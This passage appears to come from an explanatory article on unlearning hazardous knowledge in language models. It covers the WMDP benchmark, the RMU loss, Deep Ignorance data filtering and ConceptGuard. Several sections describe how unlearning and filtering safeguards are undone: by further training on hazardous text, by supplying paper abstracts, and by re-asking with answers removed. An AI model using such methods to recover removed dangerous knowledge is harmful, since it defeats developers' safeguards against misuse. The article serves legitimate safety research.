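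Li and colleagues also screened the finished questions, immediately removing any that domain experts judged sensitive based on their own view of the risks. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers then reviewed the set for compliance with American export controls.

This screening makes the benchmark safe to publish, but it also means that outsiders can't check how well the benchmark represents the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test and compared scores on it with scores on the public questions. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on both, before and after unlearning with RMU, and they conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

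This evidence is useful but limited. A test of 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points at a score of 30%. The private questions also came from the same process as the public ones, so they probably have the same gaps.

### From questions to forget corpora

The biology forget corpus contains papers that the experts used to write the questions, taken from PubMed, a database of medical research. For the retain corpus, Li and colleagues sampled general biology papers, leaving out the forget papers and any that matched keywords from the sensitive topics.

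The cybersecurity corpora came from GitHub. For the forget corpus, Li and colleagues found candidate passages with a keyword search, then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each from 0 to 10. The prompt asked for a high score only if the passage contained enough detail to carry out an attack, and a general article about hacking was supposed to score low. They kept passages that scored 9 or more, so the model's ratings determined which candidates counted as hazardous. For the retain corpus, they searched for topics such as databases and operating systems.

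*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* reports that a language model can write substitutes for these corpora, with mixed results, and that write-ups scraped from hacking contests did badly.

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, uses the corpora in this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_u(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_u(t)-M_0(t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

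$M_u(t)$ is the activation of the model being trained at token $t$, in one chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ is the original model's activation there. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random and fixed, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the forget text $x_f$ and the retain text $x_r$. The first term pushes activations on forget texts towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't process. The second keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values.

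This loss treats every word in a forget text as hazardous, so the word "the" in a virology paper gets the same treatment as the name of a virus. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that only the size of the activations mattered, not their direction. The forget and retain corpora therefore fully define the target.

### Why ordinary virology went too

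Li and colleagues made retain corpora for biology and computing but used WikiText instead, because RMU worked better when the retain texts had quite different content from the forget texts. Training on similar texts restored knowledge the model was supposed to lose. The team published the unused corpora for later methods. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU on both hazardous subjects. The last five columns come from MMLU, the general exam, where guessing also gives 25%.

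| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 70.6 |

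Both models kept most of their accuracy on college biology but dropped to about the level of guessing on virology. MMLU's virology questions are exam questions that a medical student might face, so unlearning damaged knowledge that Li and colleagues meant to keep. The drop barely shows in the overall score because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's loss of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

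Li and colleagues published chemistry questions for measurement but didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 test general knowledge, meaning basic facts about materials and their properties.

Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to people it has vetted, such as virologists and security professionals. Unlearning will remove useful knowledge, and this arrangement is meant to keep that knowledge available to those who need it, but the company would then have to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

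### Deciding document by document

Another approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had to decide whether each document in the corpus counted as hazardous.

They used two filters:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget corpus. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which let through about 92% of the main corpus.
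2. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to be hazardous. It had learned from about 198,000 examples, which included hazardous and general biology papers that experts had labelled.

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on data from which they had removed every document flagged by the keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller, more scientific corpus used at the end of training. For a second model, they also ran the classifier on the flagged documents in the smaller corpus. It classified nearly half of them as harmless, so only 4.96% of that corpus was removed. The researchers say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

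The filtered models gained little hazardous knowledge even when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach it to them through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the WMDP corpus. Models with safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much of this training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in them.

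That last result depends on what counts as unrelated. To test whether the models kept harmless biology, the researchers used MMLU's school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP's questions. This is reasonable, since a drop in virology would be hard to interpret. But RMU did its clearest damage to virology scores, so this test wouldn't reveal whether filtering had the same effect.

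The filtered models could also approximate the retrained reference that WMDP lacks. O'Brien and colleagues released them along with an unfiltered model of the same architecture. Researchers could unlearn WMDP's biology texts from the unfiltered model and compare the result with a model trained without most such material. The reference would still depend on which documents the keyword list flagged.

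Commercial developers have said much less about their choices. O'Brien and colleagues note that, by the time of their study, several makers of leading models had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

### Does the forget corpus reach beyond its own papers?

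Using WMDP to make a model safer works only if training against its corpus removes the knowledge its questions test, those questions measure dangerous knowledge, and losing that knowledge makes the model less useful to an attacker.

The drop in scores on the questions doesn't fully establish the first assumption, because the biology forget corpus includes the papers used to write the questions. Li and colleagues stress that RMU doesn't train on the questions themselves, and that they want a method that removes a whole field from limited samples. Testing RMU on questions from papers outside the corpus would show whether it does this.

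Earlier results suggest the forgetting extends beyond these papers. Pal and colleagues got about the same scores with a random 5% of the texts, so RMU can't be removing facts paper by paper. It seems to disrupt how the model handles the subject, which would also explain the loss of ordinary virology knowledge. If so, the forget corpus works more like a label for an area of knowledge than a list of what to forget, and the extent of that area depends on the method as much as on the experts.

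*Deep Ignorance* also took its filter's keywords and the text for its attacks from the same 24,453 papers, and its main test was WMDP's own questions. The results are convincing evidence that the models lacked this body of knowledge, but weaker evidence that they lacked knowledge of hazardous biology the papers don't cover.

### Do the questions measure knowledge?

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, while their unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the full set.

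The researchers also showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers dropped these questions. They also ran a second test in which they never showed the model the options together, and instead compared the probability it gave each answer.

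O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and trained models on the rewritten texts, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. Unexpectedly, this often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. Since false texts should not teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

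RMU lowers Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, well below what a test-taker could score by choosing the longest answer. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model losing test-taking habits on these questions as well as hazardous knowledge.

Low scores can mislead in the other direction too, because a model may still have knowledge that it doesn't use in its first answer. Pan and Wang took the questions that unlearned models had answered wrongly, removed the option each model had chosen, and asked again. Random guessing among the remaining three options would give 33% accuracy.

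| Unlearning method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 67.5% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| RMU | 36.8% | 34.9% |

After gradient ascent and NPO, the models did far better than guessing on this second attempt, so they still had much of the knowledge. RMU's result was close to chance, which fits another finding by Li and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of RMU-unlearned models, and these picked the right answers only slightly more often than guessing would. But when the researchers trained an RMU-unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its score recovered. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private.

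### Does knowledge amount to ability?

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that the WMDP questions test factual knowledge, while real assistance may also depend on interpreting images or using tools.

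Sceptics object that knowledge isn't the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model can't supply by answering questions. Li and colleagues reply that automated laboratories and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around the shortage of equipment. They add that even if other obstacles remain, knowledge of worse threats raises the expected damage from attackers who overcome them.

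These replies support removing the knowledge as a precaution, but they don't measure how much removal helps. Benchmark scores don't either, because a multiple-choice test doesn't involve carrying out a task. Randomised trials that give novices practical laboratory tasks and let only some of them use a model would test this much more directly.

One experiment in *Deep Ignorance* used 1,000 biology questions, written by Claude, that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer with the abstract of the relevant paper. Models trained on filtered data did poorly without the abstracts and well with them, so they lacked the facts but could still use them when given the text. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations on harmful text, also made models worse at using the abstracts. No model withstood an attack that combined the abstracts with further training on hazardous text.

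O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find a paper, a person can read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring if the model can find and combine dozens of papers that a novice wouldn't know to look for.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that a model can assemble a harmful ability from individually harmless pieces of knowledge. If so, a forget set of dangerous texts can't capture the ability, because the ability may not depend on any dangerous text. Adding every harmless piece to the forget set would mean unlearning much of biology or computing.

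The three-colour scheme already provides a partial answer. Li and colleagues note that a cyberweapon needs several components, so a model that loses knowledge of some of them becomes less helpful even if it keeps the rest. Suppose a project needs five pieces of knowledge, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right 59% of the time. If unlearning reduces one piece to a one-in-four guess, the chance drops to 16%. A developer therefore needs to remove only some part that the project requires and few other people need.

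But a user can restore the chance to 66% by looking up the missing piece and giving it to the model. The model may also be able to work out the piece from the other four, just as it could work out a family relationship from other facts. DUMIC, the method that searches for a minimal set of facts to remove, could find such routes for Harry Potter because a language model could list them. Nobody should write such a list for a weapon, because it would show how to work out the missing piece.

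Another reply is to control access to the parts instead of trying to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to use texts it is given, which is also why filtering is incomplete. It can work only while the company controls the model, since anyone with the weights can supply the texts themselves.

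### The same concept in harmful and benign use

If the parts are harmless, a developer may want the model to keep each concept and lose only its harmful uses. *ConceptGuard* tests whether current methods can do this. Its 2,583 pairs of texts cover 68 concepts, such as encryption, surveillance and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Each pair contains a harmful and a benign use of the same concept.

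The researchers started from an existing dataset of harmful prompts with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote. GPT-5 identified the concept behind each prompt, and two annotators supervised the process and merged narrow concepts into broader ones. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question about each concept and an answer similar in length and structure to the harmful one. The harmful answers form the forget set, and the harmless answers form the retain set.

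They fine-tuned each model on both sets and then applied an unlearning method. GPT-5.4 scored the answers of the unlearned models for harmfulness on harmful questions and for usefulness on benign questions. The contextual separation of a model $f$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{CtxtSep}(f)=\mathrm{HelpScore}(f)-\mathrm{HarmScore}(f).$$

A model that refuses everything scores about zero, and so does one that answers everything equally well. The table shows the results for two of the four models. Two of the rows are reference models, one trained only on the benign answers and the other on the benign answers plus refusals to the harmful prompts.

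| Model | Harmful: Qwen-2.5-3B | Harmful: Llama-3.1-8B | Useful: Qwen | Useful: Llama | Separation: Qwen | Separation: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
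| RMU | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Benign answers only | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Benign answers and refusals | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers from Qwen along with almost all the useful ones. SimNPO and RMU kept more of the useful answers, but they left the models about two to three times as harmful as before fine-tuning. RMU was the best of the four methods on both models, but it reached only about half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful answers. On Qwen, its separation was hardly better than the untouched model's.

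Plain refusal training beat every unlearning method on separation, though it made the models less useful than SimNPO or RMU did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the refusal model was trained on the harmful prompts paired with refusals, supervision that the unlearning methods didn't get. The scores also measure only whether the model declines, not whether it has lost any ability.

RMU worked better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 on the 3-billion-weight Qwen to 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. Part of this gain came from the models themselves, because separation also rose in the untouched versions, from 0.22 to 0.38. SimNPO reached 0.41 at 7 billion weights and stayed there.

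Some concepts were much harder to separate than others, and which ones were hard depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A developer therefore couldn't choose a method known to handle a particular concept well. Shrinking the forget set helped only slightly.

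The benchmark has weaknesses that probably make separation look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a method could learn to tell them apart by writing style. The test questions came from the training answers, so the scores partly measure memorisation. The researchers also taught the models the harmful answers shortly before removing them, so the results may not apply to knowledge learned in pretraining.

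The concepts in *ConceptGuard* cover moderately serious harms such as fraud and disinformation, but leave out anything inherently malicious, such as bioterrorism. Extending them to weapons would require someone to write the harmful half of each pair, which WMDP was designed to avoid.
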